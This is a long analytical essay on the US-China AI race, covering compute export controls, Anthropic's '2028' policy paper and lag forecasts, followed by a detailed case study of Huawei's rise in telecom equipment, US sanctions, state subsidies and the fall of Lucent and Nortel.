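*2028*, a policy paper that Anthropic published on its own site in May 2026, describes two possible outcomes. In one, Washington stops chip smuggling, blocks Chinese access to American chips in overseas data centres and curbs the distillation of American models, and by 2028 American models are 12 to 24 months ahead. In the other, Washington does none of this, and Chinese models are only a few months behind and spreading worldwide because they are cheap. *2028* warns in its introduction that China could overtake America, but Chinese models are slightly less capable even in the second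 scenario.

Anthropic cites a study that estimates America would have about 11 times China's compute if it tightened controls. By the formula above, that would give it a lead of about 12 months if compute grows tenfold a year and 21 months if it grows fourfold. A lead of 12 to 24 months is therefore plausible if Chinese companies can no longer make up the difference by copying.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in these policies. It sells closed models that compete with cheaper Chinese ones, and the policies would leave those rivals with less compute and make its own models harder to copy. Nvidia has the opposite interest. The newsletter ChinAI's *Anthropic's Dogma on US-China AI Competition* accuses Anthropic of "unfounded confidence in asserted opinions." The criticism has some merit. Anthropic calls the controls "incredibly successful" and says Chinese models are still close because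 of loopholes, so either a large gap or a small one would seem to support its view.

### Staying close with less compute

The main objection is that Chinese companies have stayed close with far less compute. The AI Futures Project's forecast of a three-to-six-month lag has held up so far, even though China has a smaller share of compute than the forecast assumed and Chinese companies are still building data centres separately. ByteDance and DeepSeek, for example, each plan their own in Ulanqab, Inner Mongolia. Compute alone would suggest a lag of eight months or more. The American share of compute also grew in 2024 and 2025 without any clear increase in the lag.

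Part of the explanation is that Chinese companies use smuggled and rented American chips and learn from American models, and Washington can try to stop both. But Chinese companies have also become more efficient. Moonshot's founder, Yang Zhilin, said at AGI-Next that a training method called Muon had doubled what the company's models learned from a given amount of text. Lin said that teams short of chips have to fit their algorithms closely to their hardware, while richer teams have little incentive to do so.

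Anthropic argues that better algorithms are a "multiplier of compute, not a substitute for it." If a new method doubles what each chip can do, a company with 100,000 chips gains the equivalent of 100,000 more, while a company with 20,000 gains only 20,000, so the ratio between them stays at five to one. Chinese developers publish much of their work, so American companies can usually adopt their methods. Finding new methods also takes compute, which favours the American companies.

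I think this reply is mostly right, but it doesn't cover every kind of efficiency. Software that compensates for slow connections between chips, for example, is much less useful to a company whose connections are already fast. And if extra compute starts to bring smaller gains, a constant ratio will matter less.

### What this view predicts

If this view is right, American companies should still be first with every important new ability at the end of 2028. Chinese companies should be three to six months behind according to the AI Futures Project's forecast, or 12 to 24 months behind according to Anthropic's if Washington closes the loopholes. The November rule offers a partial test. If officials enforce it well and Chinese models are still no more than six months behind in 2028 on tests their developers couldn't prepare for, compute matters less than Anthropic thinks. If a Chinese company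 leads on such tests for several months while America has five times as much compute as China, that would cast serious doubt on the whole view.

Chinese-made chips probably won't threaten the American lead by then. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* puts Huawei's output of AI compute at less than 4 percent of Nvidia's in 2026, and perhaps 1 percent by 2028 without foreign memory. The 2030s are less certain. If enforcement stays weak, the AI Futures Project expects the American lead to shrink to almost nothing by 2030 and thinks China could make large numbers of advanced chips in the early 2030s. If enforcement becomes strict, it thinks China could reach that scale in the late 2030s, and it expects a strong American lead to last until 2035 or beyond. It also expects China to be in a strong position if AI doesn't start rapidly improving itself until the 2030s.

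## How Huawei rose in telecoms, and what sanctions did to it

Huawei spent years selling low-end telecom equipment in poorer markets before it outgrew all its Western rivals. From 2019 the US government cut it off from the best foreign chips, and some parts of the company suffered far more than others. This is relevant to the skeptics' case because the US later did the same to China's AI companies.

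Telecom equipment is the machinery that phone companies, or operators, buy to run their networks. It includes switches that connect calls, base stations that exchange radio signals with mobile phones, and optical gear and routers that carry traffic over long distances. Operators buy it in large contracts and keep it for years. Mobile networks move to a new generation of technology every 10 to 15 years, from 2G in the 1990s to 5G around 2019, and each change gives suppliers a chance to win each other's customers.

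### From reseller to national champion

Ren Zhengfei, a former military engineer, founded Huawei in 1987 in Shenzhen, one of the special zones where China was trying out a market economy. The company began by reselling other firms' telephone switches. Phenomenal World's *Huawei the Hydra* (2025), a review of Eva Dou's history of the company, reports that China at the time imported all its telecom equipment from companies such as Ericsson of Sweden, Nokia of Finland and Siemens of Germany. These imports used up scarce foreign currency and left the government dependent on foreigners for basic infrastructure. Ren told President Jiang Zemin that a country without its own switches was like a country without an army.

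The government first offered foreign companies access to the Chinese market in exchange for technology. In 1984 it set up Shanghai Bell, a joint venture with a Belgian manufacturer. Other joint ventures followed, and by the 1990s they were making most of China's telecom equipment inside the country. Shanghai Bell also trained a generation of Chinese engineers. Chinese research institutes, including one belonging to the army, studied Shanghai Bell's technology and designed the first Chinese digital switch, a device that routes calls using software. A new state-owned company, Great Dragon, was to sell it.

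Huawei had no such official start. It took apart Chinese and foreign equipment to learn how to design its own, according to *The Huawei Moment* (Rubin, Loera Martinez and colleagues, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. By the early 1990s the company had moved from reselling products to making its own, and it sold its digital switches first in rural areas.

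The Chinese government first chose Great Dragon as its national champion, the company a state backs as its country's leading competitor. Phenomenal World reports that software problems in Great Dragon's switches more or less knocked it out of the market. According to Rubin and colleagues, Beijing named Huawei a national champion in 1996 and began explicitly protecting Chinese equipment makers from foreign competition. By then Huawei had been in business for nine years and already had products and customers. Huawei's history is weak evidence that the Chinese government can pick a winner in advance, since the government's first pick failed.

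By the end of 1999 Huawei was the most profitable telecom equipment company in China, largely because of big contracts with two state-owned operators, China Telecom and China Mobile. It was still a minor supplier outside China.

### Two decades of expansion abroad

Huawei won its first contract outside mainland China in 1996, for a switching system in Hong Kong. It formed a joint venture in Russia in 1997, and a year later it was the largest supplier of certain network equipment in Kenya. By 2001 it was running training centres in Angola, Egypt and Nigeria, which created local jobs and taught engineers to use its products. By 2005 it had entered Latin America through a joint venture in Brazil, in which it invested 30 million yuan (less than $4 million at the time).

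Huawei also sold to countries that Western governments distrusted, including Iraq and Iran. These sales gave it a foothold abroad but later caused trouble. In the early 2000s American officials were already asking whether its projects in Iraq had broken United Nations sanctions.

Low prices were not enough at first, because Huawei's foreign rivals had more experience and more money. Rubin and colleagues describe a restructuring in which the company decided to focus on the next generation of technology instead of only undercutting rivals on the current one. It put 4 billion yuan and 3,500 research staff into 3G, and developed equipment for all three competing 3G standards. It also formed joint ventures with companies it was trying to catch, including Lucent and Nokia, and by the early 2000s it had set up ten research centres with European and American partners.

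Huawei, the best-known example of a Chinese company overtaking its Western rivals, might have become part of an American company. After the American network equipment maker Cisco sued it in 2003 for copying software, Ren considered selling the whole business to Motorola.

By the mid-2000s Huawei had about 10 percent of the world market for mobile network equipment. In 2005 the UK agreed to install its equipment, a deal that Dou credits with opening Western markets to the company. Phenomenal World reports that by 2015 Huawei was supplying half of Europe's 4G equipment. Chinese state banks helped by lending to its foreign customers.

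Rubin and colleagues also credit Huawei with about half of the global 4G market, mostly in emerging economies. That is probably too high, since Huawei's share of all telecom equipment was 28 percent in 2019 and it was almost shut out of North America, one of the largest markets. Huawei had still come a long way. In 1996 it had only just set up teams to work on 2G, which other companies had already brought to market. For 4G, the body that sets mobile standards, 3GPP, approved 665 of Huawei's proposals, about a quarter of the total.

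Huawei says it spent more than $600 million on 5G research between 2009 and 2013, years before 5G phones went on sale, and another $1.4 billion in 2017 and 2018. Rubin and colleagues considered it the only company that could supply every part of a 5G network. Huawei was also the world's bestselling smartphone maker by 2020, according to Phenomenal World.

Huawei needed almost 20 years to reach a tenth of the mobile equipment market and about 14 more to reach 28 percent of the market for all telecom equipment. The two figures cover different markets, but they suggest that even in its best years Huawei gained only one or two points of market share a year.

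### How much of the market was China

Dell'Oro Group, a market research firm, estimates each supplier's share of revenue from six kinds of network equipment. The 2019 and 2020 figures below come from IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’ Oro*, and those for the first half of 2025 come from Kizhakedath's *Huawei hikes share in global telecom equipment market*.

| Supplier | World, 2019 | World, 2020 | World, first half of 2025 | Outside China, first half of 2025 |
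|---|---|---|---|---|
| Huawei | 28% | 31% | 31% | 21% |
| Nokia | 16% | 15% | 13% | 17% |
| Ericsson | 14% | 15% | 12% | 16% |
| ZTE (China) | 9% | 10% | 10% | 4% |
| Cisco (US) | 7% | 6% | 4% | 6% |
| Ciena (US) | 3% | 3% | 4% | 4% |
| Samsung (South Korea) | 3% | 2% | 2% | 3% |

Huawei's market share peaked in 2020, a year after American sanctions began, at slightly more than Nokia's and Ericsson's combined. That doesn't show the sanctions were useless, because much of the gain came from China, where operators were building 5G networks faster than anyone else. Outside China, Nokia and Ericsson both improved their positions in radio equipment that year.

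Huawei's total revenue, which includes phones, shows the same split more clearly. Converge Digest reports that revenue from China rose by 15.4 percent in 2020 to 584.9 billion yuan, two-thirds of the company's total. Revenue fell by 12.2 percent in Europe, the Middle East and Africa, by 8.7 percent in the rest of Asia, and by 24.5 percent in the Americas. Overall, revenue outside China fell by about 13 percent, even though Huawei's total revenue grew.

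In 2025, Nokia's and Ericsson's shares of the world telecom equipment market were both about a quarter smaller than their shares outside China. That would be true if China made up about a quarter of the market and the two companies sold almost nothing there. On those assumptions, a rough estimate is that Huawei had around 60 percent of the Chinese market and earned about half of its telecom equipment revenue there.

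The other half came from countries where Huawei had to compete with Nokia and Ericsson. Dell'Oro puts Huawei's share at 31 percent worldwide and 40 percent excluding North America. If Huawei sells almost nothing in North America, that region makes up a little over a fifth of the market, and Huawei's share outside China and North America is about 30 percent. So the protected home market made Huawei much bigger, but Huawei would be a leading supplier without it.

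Its lead is weaker in radio equipment, meaning the base stations and antennas of mobile networks. In 2021 Huawei and ZTE were gaining share in China while Ericsson and Nokia were gaining everywhere else, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Dell’Oro* (2021). Another research firm, Omdia, ranked Huawei first worldwide for 2025 but second to Ericsson outside China. TelecomTV's *RAN market stabilises at $35bn* gives Omdia's ranking by region:

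| Region | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| North America | Ericsson | Nokia | Samsung |
| Europe | Ericsson | Nokia | Huawei |
| Asia and Oceania | Huawei | ZTE | Ericsson |
| Middle East and Africa | Huawei | Nokia | Ericsson |
| Latin America and the Caribbean | Huawei | Ericsson | Nokia |

If Huawei really was supplying half of Europe's 4G equipment in 2015, it has since lost ground there, while Western companies have lost ground in China. Ericsson's staff in Northeast Asia fell from about 14,000 in mid-2021 to roughly 9,500 within a few years, according to IEEE ComSoc's *China’s telecom industry rapid growth in 2025 eludes Nokia and Ericsson*. The market is splitting into a Chinese part and a Western part, with open competition mainly in countries that belong to neither.

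### How Washington cut Huawei off

American officials had distrusted Huawei for years before they restricted its supplies. In 2011 the company sold Iran systems that let the police track the location of mobile phones. In 2012 the House Intelligence Committee questioned executives from Huawei and ZTE and concluded that both posed a risk to national security. In 2018 Australia became the first country to explicitly ban the two companies from its 5G networks.

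Much of the public argument was about suspected spying by Huawei, but documents leaked by Edward Snowden showed that the American National Security Agency had itself broken into Huawei's servers and tried to use the company's equipment to spy on other countries. Some American officials worried more that China might be able to disrupt any network that ran on Chinese equipment in a crisis.

On May 15, 2019, the Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List. The company lost access to American chips and to Google's version of Android, which includes the apps that phone buyers outside China expect. But its subsidiary HiSilicon designed many of its chips, and TSMC could still make them.

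The Commerce Department ended that in 2020. Its new rule barred any company that used American chipmaking equipment, whether American or foreign, from supplying chips to Huawei. TSMC depends on that equipment, so it had to stop supplying Huawei. HiSilicon could still design advanced chips, but the factories able to make them were not allowed to.

Huawei had prepared for this by spending billions of dollars on a stock of chips meant to last two years, and HiSilicon had worked for years on substitutes for foreign parts, which the company called "spare tires." This gave Huawei more time for products that needed few chips, but not for phones, which it sold by the tens of millions. In 2020 Ren sold Honor, Huawei's popular brand of cheaper phones, for $15 billion. Throughout this period his daughter Meng Wanzhou, the company's finance chief, was under house arrest in Canada because American prosecutors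 had charged her in connection with sanctions on Iran.

### The fall in revenue

Huawei's revenue grew by almost a fifth in both 2018 and 2019. Growth slowed to 3.8 percent in 2020, and revenue fell in the last quarter of that year, according to Fortune (2021).

| Year | Revenue (billion yuan) | Change |
|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 721 | up 19.5% |
| 2019 | 859 | up 19.1% |
| 2020 | 891 | up 3.8% |
| 2021 | 637 | down 28.6% |
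| 2023 | 704 | up 11% in two years |
| 2024 | 862 | up 22.4% |
| 2025 | 881 | up 2.2% |

The revenue totals for 2020 and 2025 come from Huawei (2021) and Huawei (2026), the 2021 total from Huawei's *Annual Report 2021*, and the 2024 total from eNCA's *Huawei reports slowing revenue growth in 2025*. The totals for 2018, 2019 and 2023 are calculated from these and published growth rates. Phenomenal World puts the fall in 2021 at 27 percent and The Standard's *Huawei posts 2.2 percent growth in annual revenue* puts it at 29 percent, but the company's totals of 891.4 and 636.8 billion yuan give 28.6 percent.

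Huawei's yearly revenue fell by nearly $40 billion. That was more than Neil Shah of the research firm Counterpoint had estimated in March 2021, when he told Fortune that the restrictions could cost Huawei about $30 billion that year. Part of the drop came from the sale of its Honor brand, though Huawei probably would not have sold Honor without the sanctions.

Almost all the damage from sanctions was to Huawei's phone business. Huawei described its 2021 sales to telecom operators as stable, and its sales to other businesses grew. This is probably because network equipment depends less on a steady supply of new chips. Each expensive phone Huawei sold needed one of that year's newest processors. Operators buy far fewer base stations, keep them for years, and don't need them to run Google's apps. A stock of chips therefore lasts much longer in the network business, and an older chip does less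 harm to the product.

Huawei could also afford to wait. Its net profit rose from 64.6 billion yuan in 2020 to 113.7 billion in 2021, probably largely because of the sale of Honor. It kept about 195,000 employees, only 2,000 fewer than a year earlier, and raised research spending to 142.7 billion yuan, or 22.4 percent of revenue, the highest share in ten years. Huawei's *Annual Report 2020* says that employees own the whole company and that no government agency holds shares. Whatever influence the state has over it, Huawei had no outside shareholders who could demand that it cut research to protect dividends.

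### The recovery

In August 2023 Huawei released the Mate 60 Pro, a 5G phone with an advanced processor made in China. American officials had designed the controls to prevent this. The phone showed that a Chinese factory could make such chips without TSMC, but not how many it could make or at what cost. Huawei probably shipped more than 45 million phones in 2024, at least 25 percent more than in 2023, but chip yields still limited the company, according to Fidelity's *After years of survival, China's Huawei returns to revenue peak*.

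In December 2024 Huawei launched a phone operating system, written entirely in-house, to replace Android. By 2025 the company was again the top seller of smartphones in China. Its recovery in phones has since slowed. Revenue from consumer products rose by 38.3 percent in 2024 but by only 1.6 percent in 2025, to 344.5 billion yuan, while the Chinese phone market shrank.

Huawei's total revenue in 2025 was its second highest ever, about 1 percent below the 2020 record, but the company had missed five years of growth. It had previously doubled in size every four years. If revenue had grown by 10 percent a year after 2020, about half the earlier rate, it would have passed 1.4 trillion yuan in 2025, 60 percent more than the actual figure. Huawei might not have managed that even without sanctions, since its phone sales could not have kept growing so fast forever.

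Huawei's business has also changed since Washington sanctioned it. The company has moved into car technology, where revenue rose 72 percent in 2025 to about 45 billion yuan, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Huawei FY2025*. Infrastructure, which includes telecom networks and computing hardware such as the Ascend AI chips, brought in 42.6 percent of Huawei's total revenue, and consumer products brought in 39.1 percent.

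Telecom networks make up less of Huawei's business than its reputation suggests. TelecomTV's *Huawei still the one to catch in global telco tech sector* estimates that the global telecom network market was worth about $87 billion in 2025 and that Huawei had almost a third of it. That would be about $27 billion, a little over a fifth of the company's $126 billion in revenue.

Huawei's research spending reached 192.3 billion yuan in 2025, 35 percent more than in 2021. In the first half of 2026 it rose 25 percent from a year earlier, to 121.4 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Huawei’s First-Half Profit Falls 36% Amid Record R&D Spending* (2026). That was 26 percent of revenue, which rose 9.6 percent to 467.8 billion yuan. If revenue grows as fast in the second half, it will reach about 965 billion yuan for 2026 and pass Huawei's 2020 record.

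This growth has come with lower profits. Huawei's net profit fell by 36 percent to 23.8 billion yuan because of the research spending and much higher component prices, as BNN Bloomberg's *Huawei H1 profit drop quickens to 36 per cent on rising costs* (2026) also reports. The company kept about 5 yuan of every 100 it took in as profit, compared with about 8 in 2025.

### Still first in networks

Huawei stayed at the top of the telecom market after the sanctions. RCR Wireless' *Telecom equipment market rebounds* reports that Huawei's share has grown by about three percentage points since the American restrictions began. Dell'Oro's estimates put all of that growth in 2020, when China was building 5G, and show little change since. Huawei had been gaining share for more than a decade before the sanctions, so even a steady share is a slowdown.

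Huawei is as strong as ever, though, where governments allow it to sell. Outside North America, its market share reached a record 41 percent in 2025, according to Signal Integrity Journal (2026), and it ranked first in all six kinds of equipment that Dell'Oro tracks. Dell'Oro's analysts said this was because Huawei sells a complete range of equipment, spends more on research than its competitors, and has responded to the bans by concentrating on the countries still open to it.

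Huawei was still gaining share outside China in the first half of 2026, while Ericsson and Nokia together lost about three percentage points there, according to IEEE ComSoc's *Telecom Equipment Market Extends Recovery as AI Infrastructure Spending Accelerates* (2026). This is partly because sales of optical equipment and routers, which AI data centres need, grew fast, while sales of mobile network equipment were flat.

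Huawei's home market for networks has started to shrink. China's three big operators plan to spend 24 percent less on connectivity in 2026 and 40 percent more on computing. These customers, whose contracts made Huawei the most profitable equipment maker in China in the 1990s, are shifting their spending to AI infrastructure.

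## Why Huawei won

There are three main explanations for Huawei's success. The first is support from the Chinese state, which gave the company cheap credit, tax breaks and a protected market. The second is Huawei's own work in doing research and building what operators wanted. The third is the collapse of North American equipment makers just as Huawei was starting to sell abroad. Most people who have studied the case think all three played a part but disagree about which mattered most.

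### What the $75 billion was

The best-known estimate of state support for Huawei is up to $75 billion, from Yap's (2019) Wall Street Journal article *State Support Helped Fuel Huawei's Global Rise*. Yap based the estimate on company statements, land records and other public documents.

| Kind of support | Amount | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Credit lines for Huawei's customers | more than $30 billion | two decades to 2019 |
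| Loans, export credits and other finance for Huawei or its customers | about $16 billion | since 1998 |
| Tax savings | up to $25 billion | 2008 to 2018 |
| Discounts on land | about $2 billion | 2014 to 2018 |
| Grants | $1.6 billion | since 2008 |

The first two rows add up to the $46 billion that Yap attributes to state lenders. But a credit line is only a promise to lend up to a limit, and the borrower has to repay the money. The subsidy in a loan is the difference between what the borrower pays and what an ordinary lender would charge. Yap found that Chinese state banks lent to Huawei's customers in poorer countries at about 3 percent, around half of China's benchmark rate. If the market rate is 6 percent, the subsidy in a ten-year loan at 3 percent, repaid in equal instalments, is worth about 14 percent of the sum borrowed.

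On those terms, $30 billion of credit would contain about $4 billion of subsidy if customers used all of it, but they probably didn't. Huawei's deputy chairman, Ken Hu, said in 2011 that customers had borrowed $10 billion since 2004. Later that year the company put the figure at $2.99 billion. Hart and Link (2020) noted the contradiction in *There Is a Solution to the Huawei Challenge*, a study for the Center for American Progress, a Washington think tank. In 2019 a spokesman told Yap that customers had seldom used more than 10 percent of the available credit. Some of the $16 billion in the second row may also have come from the same credit lines, in which case the total counts that money twice.

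The tax savings are therefore probably the largest subsidy in the table. Huawei says it spent more than $73 billion on research and development over the decade, according to Huawei Central's *Huawei shuts down report of receiving $75 billion support from Chinese state*, so the $25 billion would have covered about a third of its research spending. If we count the whole $46 billion from state lenders at 14 percent of its face value, total support comes to about $35 billion. This rough figure is too high if customers left most of the credit lines unused, and too low if many of them could not have borrowed at 6 percent from anyone.

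The day after the Journal's article came out, Huawei said it rested on "false information and poor reasoning" and threatened to sue (SiliconANGLE's *Huawei slams report that China's government subsidized its global rise* (2019)). The newspaper stood by the article (Inverse's *Huawei is very unhappy with the Wall Street Journal*). Karl Song, a Huawei vice-president, replied in more detail in South China Morning Post's *Huawei says relationship with Chinese government 'no different'*. He said that any technology company in China could claim the same support, that 90 percent of Huawei's working capital came from its own business, and that the $30 billion credit line funded loans to customers, not to Huawei. He also said that research subsidies from all governments had come to less than 0.3 percent of Huawei's revenue over ten years.

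The last figure is consistent with Yap's grants, which were small for Huawei but still 17 times what Nokia reported over five years. Ericsson reported none. Song was also right that the credit line was not Huawei's money. His claim that Huawei had "never received any additional or special treatment" is harder to accept. In Dongguan, the company bought more than a dozen plots of state land for a research campus, mostly without rival bidders, at 10 to 50 percent of the average price for similar land.

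Around 1998, anonymous accusers said that Huawei was evading taxes, which local officials had been waiving or reducing for years. Huawei's business slumped. The mayor of Shenzhen took the problem to Vice Premier Wu Bangguo, who hesitated because he considered Huawei a private company. He eventually sent auditors, who cleared Huawei within weeks. A total of grants and loans hardly reflects this help, or the 30 million yuan loan that Shenzhen's party secretary arranged when Huawei had no collateral. These small favours, given when Huawei was weak, may have helped it more than the billions in tax breaks it received later.

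### How a loan wins a contract

An operator has to pay for a network before the network earns anything. Export credit solves this problem. A bank in the seller's country lends the operator the money to pay the seller, and the operator repays the loan over years. Hart and Link report that Chinese officials call the arrangement between state bank, foreign operator and Huawei an "iron triangle." Equipment companies told Hart and Link that Chinese banks could offer low interest rates and, reportedly, up to three years before the first payment. Huawei's competitors mostly worked with commercial banks that wanted repayment to start at once.

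In 2009 Huawei pitched Pakistan's government a surveillance system for Islamabad. The government wanted it but had no money for it, and Pakistan's rules required competitive bidding. The Export-Import Bank of China offered to lend $124.7 million for 20 years and waive most of the 3 percent interest if Pakistan chose Huawei. According to court filings that Yap cites, the government agreed and did not seek bids.

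Suppose Pakistan paid no interest, repaid the loan in 20 equal yearly instalments, and could otherwise have borrowed at 6 percent. At the time of the loan, those instalments would have been worth about $71.5 million, 43 percent less than the sum borrowed. A rival with an ordinary loan would have had to cut its price by 43 percent to match the offer, but the loan's condition prevented rivals from competing.

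Hart and Link found 99 loans for Huawei projects in 46 countries between 1997 and 2019, worth just under $14.8 billion. They could find interest rates for only 32, half of which were at 2 percent or less. Africa had the most loans, 57, worth $4.7 billion, all to governments or state companies. Europe had only 14, but these were worth $4.4 billion, and 13 went to private companies. Export credit was therefore useful to Huawei in rich markets as well as poor ones. Good Authority's *How Huawei could survive Trump* describes a separate count by Johns Hopkins University researchers, who found 47 loan-backed projects in Africa from 2000 to 2017, worth nearly $3.4 billion.

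These sums are small beside Huawei's sales, which were about $105 billion in 2018 alone. The banks don't publish their terms, so Hart and Link surely missed some loans, but cheap credit could have paid for a large share of Huawei's sales only if they missed most of them. A loan could still matter beyond its size if it helped Huawei win a first contract, because operators could not easily mix different suppliers' mobile equipment, and the company that won the first contract had a good chance of winning the next one.

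Other governments support telecom exports too. Sweden's export agencies had provided about $10 billion in credit support to the country's technology and telecom companies as of 2018, according to Yap. Robert Atkinson of ITIF recounts in *Who Lost Lucent?* (American Affairs, 2020) that Ericsson beat AT&T's equipment business to an $88 million contract in 1986 because Sweden tied foreign aid to the purchase. China went further than Sweden, mainly in how much it would lend and on what terms.

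### The home market came early and late

Hart and Link think that guaranteed sales in China have become worth more to Huawei than direct subsidies, and several of the equipment companies they interviewed agreed. In the 1990s the government put tariffs on imported equipment, told buyers to prefer Chinese products and arranged loans for them. Huawei became the largest supplier of digital switches in China in 1998.

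Chinese suppliers together had less than 5 percent of China's mobile equipment market until 1999 (Joo, Oh and Lee, 2016, *Catch-up Strategy of an Emerging Firm in an Emerging Country*). In the early 2000s Huawei could not break into the core of China's main mobile networks, where Ericsson and other foreign companies were strong, and it missed the chance to supply a new network built to a rival standard. Huawei went abroad partly because it was losing at home, and by 2005 it was earning more outside China than inside.

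Heavy protection in mobile equipment came later. In 2008 foreign suppliers still had a substantial share of China's 3G market. Hart and Link report that Beijing ordered the state-owned operators to buy at least 70 percent of their 4G equipment from Huawei and ZTE, and China accounted for about 40 percent of the world 4G market. But Huawei had already been the world's second-largest supplier of telecom infrastructure since 2009. The home market kept Huawei alive in the 1990s and made it much bigger in the 2010s, but it does little to explain how Huawei broke into Europe in the years between.

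### Was Huawei only cheaper?

Huawei's prices were typically about 30 percent below its rivals'. The company has attributed this to cheaper labour, faster innovation, better management and "laziness" among competitors. The European Commission suspected subsidies and began an inquiry in 2010. Its trade commissioner, Karel De Gucht, said that state support let Huawei underbid rivals by up to 70 percent. The Commission never imposed duties, and in 2014 it settled for a promise that European companies would get better access to the Chinese market. Hart and Link say China has since restricted access further.

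Huawei needed more than low prices to win its first 3G contract in Europe. In 2004 it beat Ericsson to a contract with Telfort, a Dutch operator, by offering a new kind of base station that let Telfort upgrade its existing sites instead of building new ones. This cut the total cost of owning the network by a third. In 2003 Huawei had failed to qualify as a supplier to British Telecom. It reorganised in response, and British Telecom accepted it in 2005.

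Joo and colleagues tried to test this by comparing the European patent applications that Huawei and Ericsson filed between 2000 and 2010, 2,364 from Huawei and 5,390 from Ericsson. They chose Europe because Chinese patents would have overstated Huawei's strength and American ones would have understated it, since Huawei sold so little in the United States.

First they checked that Huawei and Ericsson were working on similar things. They measured similarity as Σ*pq* / √(Σ*p*² × Σ*q*²), where *p* and *q* are the shares of each company's patents that fall in a given technical field, and the sums are over all fields. The result is 1 when two companies divide their patents among fields in the same way and 0 when they have no field in common. Huawei and Ericsson scored 0.912, compared with an average of 0.75 for American manufacturers in the same industry.

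The rest of the study relies on citations. A patent cites the earlier inventions it builds on, so citations give a rough idea of where a company gets its knowledge and how useful others find its work.

| What the authors measured | What they found |
|---|---|
| Average citations that each patent received | Huawei was ahead of Ericsson throughout |
| Share of Huawei's citations that went to Ericsson | fell over the decade |
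| Share of citations going to outside patents that both companies cited | 0.045, compared with 0.39 for Samsung and Sony |
| Share of citations to a company's own patents | Huawei's rose close to Ericsson's by the late 2000s |
| Citations to scientific papers | Huawei cited more until near the end of the period |
| Age of the patents cited | Huawei cited newer ones until near the end of the period |

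They conclude that Huawei began by imitating Ericsson and then found its own technical path, and that this mattered more than low costs, the home market or government support. They also note that Huawei overtook Ericsson in revenue in 2012, several years after overtaking it in patents.

The study has good evidence that Huawei was technically capable, but not enough to support its ranking of the causes of Huawei's success. It has no data on prices or loans, so it can't show whether Huawei won more contracts through its technology or its credit. State money may also have paid for some of the research. The comparison of patent quality is doubtful before about 2006, as the study partly acknowledges. In 2000 Huawei filed three European patents and Ericsson 871, and a company that files so few will pick its best. The comparison is more convincing from 2006, when the two companies filed similar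 numbers and Huawei still led on quality. Ericsson hardly ever cited Huawei's patents. The study interprets this as a sign that the two were on different technical paths, but Ericsson's engineers may have found little in those patents that they could use.

Huawei invested in its capability, putting more than 10 percent of its revenue into research since the 1990s and setting up over twenty research centres in Europe and the United States, according to Phenomenal World. It also worked hard on standards, the shared technical rules that let equipment from different companies communicate. A company whose inventions become part of a standard collects fees from everyone who uses them. By late 2019 Huawei had sent 3,098 engineers to 5G standards meetings, while Qualcomm, the largest American contributor, had sent 1,701. Hart and Link estimate that taking part costs about $300,000 per engineer per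 year, so Huawei's 400 full-time standards staff would cost around $120 million a year.

The state also helped Huawei. In 2016 the standards body 3GPP had to choose a method for correcting transmission errors in 5G. Qualcomm had the more proven method, and Huawei backed another, called polar codes, based on work it had bought from a Turkish inventor. Chinese industry bodies reportedly told all Chinese companies to vote with Huawei, even Lenovo, which preferred Qualcomm's method. The members adopted Qualcomm's method for one channel and polar codes for another, a result for which Huawei needed a usable invention as well as the votes. Hart and Link think polar codes would have lost on merit, though participants from rival companies would have had reason to tell them so.

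### How much did it copy?

Some of Huawei's early progress came from other companies' work. Cisco sued it in 2003 over router software, saying that Huawei's products contained complete strings of text from Cisco's source code, the same bugs, and passages from its manuals. Huawei admitted that an employee had copied 2 percent of the router software, and a Texas court barred it from selling the disputed products. Huawei then set up a joint venture with 3Com, another American company, which asked the court to declare the venture's products free of stolen code. Rubin and colleagues cite analysts who think 3Com's code replaced Cisco's and Huawei escaped any significant cost.

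American prosecutors later charged Huawei with stealing secrets from T-Mobile between 2012 and 2014, including details of Tappy, a robot for testing phones. Another indictment alleged that Huawei had misappropriated American companies' technology since 2000 and paid bonuses to staff who obtained competitors' confidential information. Neither case had reached a verdict when Rubin and colleagues wrote in 2021. A 2012 congressional report accused the company of "reckless disregard" for other companies' intellectual property.

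Huawei also learned by legal means. Its first large digital switch, launched in 1993, drew on the work of engineers it had hired from the state-owned Great Dragon. According to Atkinson, Ericsson's early growth involved "modest industrial espionage" against Western Electric, AT&T's manufacturing arm. Copying probably saved Huawei years in switches and routers, but it can't explain the base stations it supplied to Telfort, which its rivals did not have, or much of its lead in 5G.

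### The collapse in North America

In 1999 the world's two largest telecom equipment makers were Lucent, an American company, and Nortel, a Canadian one. Ten years later neither existed as an independent business.

Both grew out of AT&T, a regulated monopoly that ran most of the American telephone system for much of the twentieth century. It owned the long-distance network, the local phone companies, the manufacturer Western Electric and a research arm, Bell Labs. Because the phone companies bought from Western Electric and telephone bills paid for the research, Bell Labs could spend years on a problem. It produced the transistor, the laser and the solar cell, and its basic research won six Nobel prizes, according to the National Academies' *Renewing U.S. Telecommunications Research* (2006).

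The Justice Department thought AT&T's monopoly was bad for consumers. In 1982 AT&T agreed to give up its local phone companies, which could then buy equipment from anyone. In the mid-1990s AT&T spun off Western Electric and most of Bell Labs as Lucent, because the local companies now competed with it and were reluctant to buy its equipment.

Lucent did very well at first. According to *The Rise and Demise of Lucent Technologies*, by Lazonick and March, it had revenue of $38.3 billion and 153,000 staff in 1999. By 2006 its revenue had fallen to $8.8 billion and its staff to 29,800. That year it merged with Alcatel of France, and Nokia later bought the combined company. Research spending fell from about $5 billion a year in 1998–2000 to $1.2 billion in 2004–2006, though some of these declines came from spinning off businesses. Nortel, whose accounts were so irregular that analysts stopped trusting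 them, filed for bankruptcy protection in January 2009.

Atkinson blames much of the decline of Lucent and Nortel on a 1996 law that opened local phone service to competition. More than 2,000 new phone companies sprang up, and Lucent and Nortel lent them money to buy equipment. By 2000 Lucent had about $1.5 billion in outstanding loans to them and Nortel had $1.4 billion. Then the internet bubble burst and the new companies went bankrupt. Huawei's foreign customers also bought on credit, but if a customer with a state bank loan fails, the bank bears most of the loss, not Huawei.

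Both companies had also spent billions on acquisitions to keep their share prices rising, and then cut deeply when sales fell. Ericsson lost 49 percent of its sales in the same crash, between 2001 and 2003, but cut its research staff by only 34 percent. Atkinson thinks it could do this because a Swedish bank and the Wallenberg family controlled its votes and were willing to accept losses until the market recovered.

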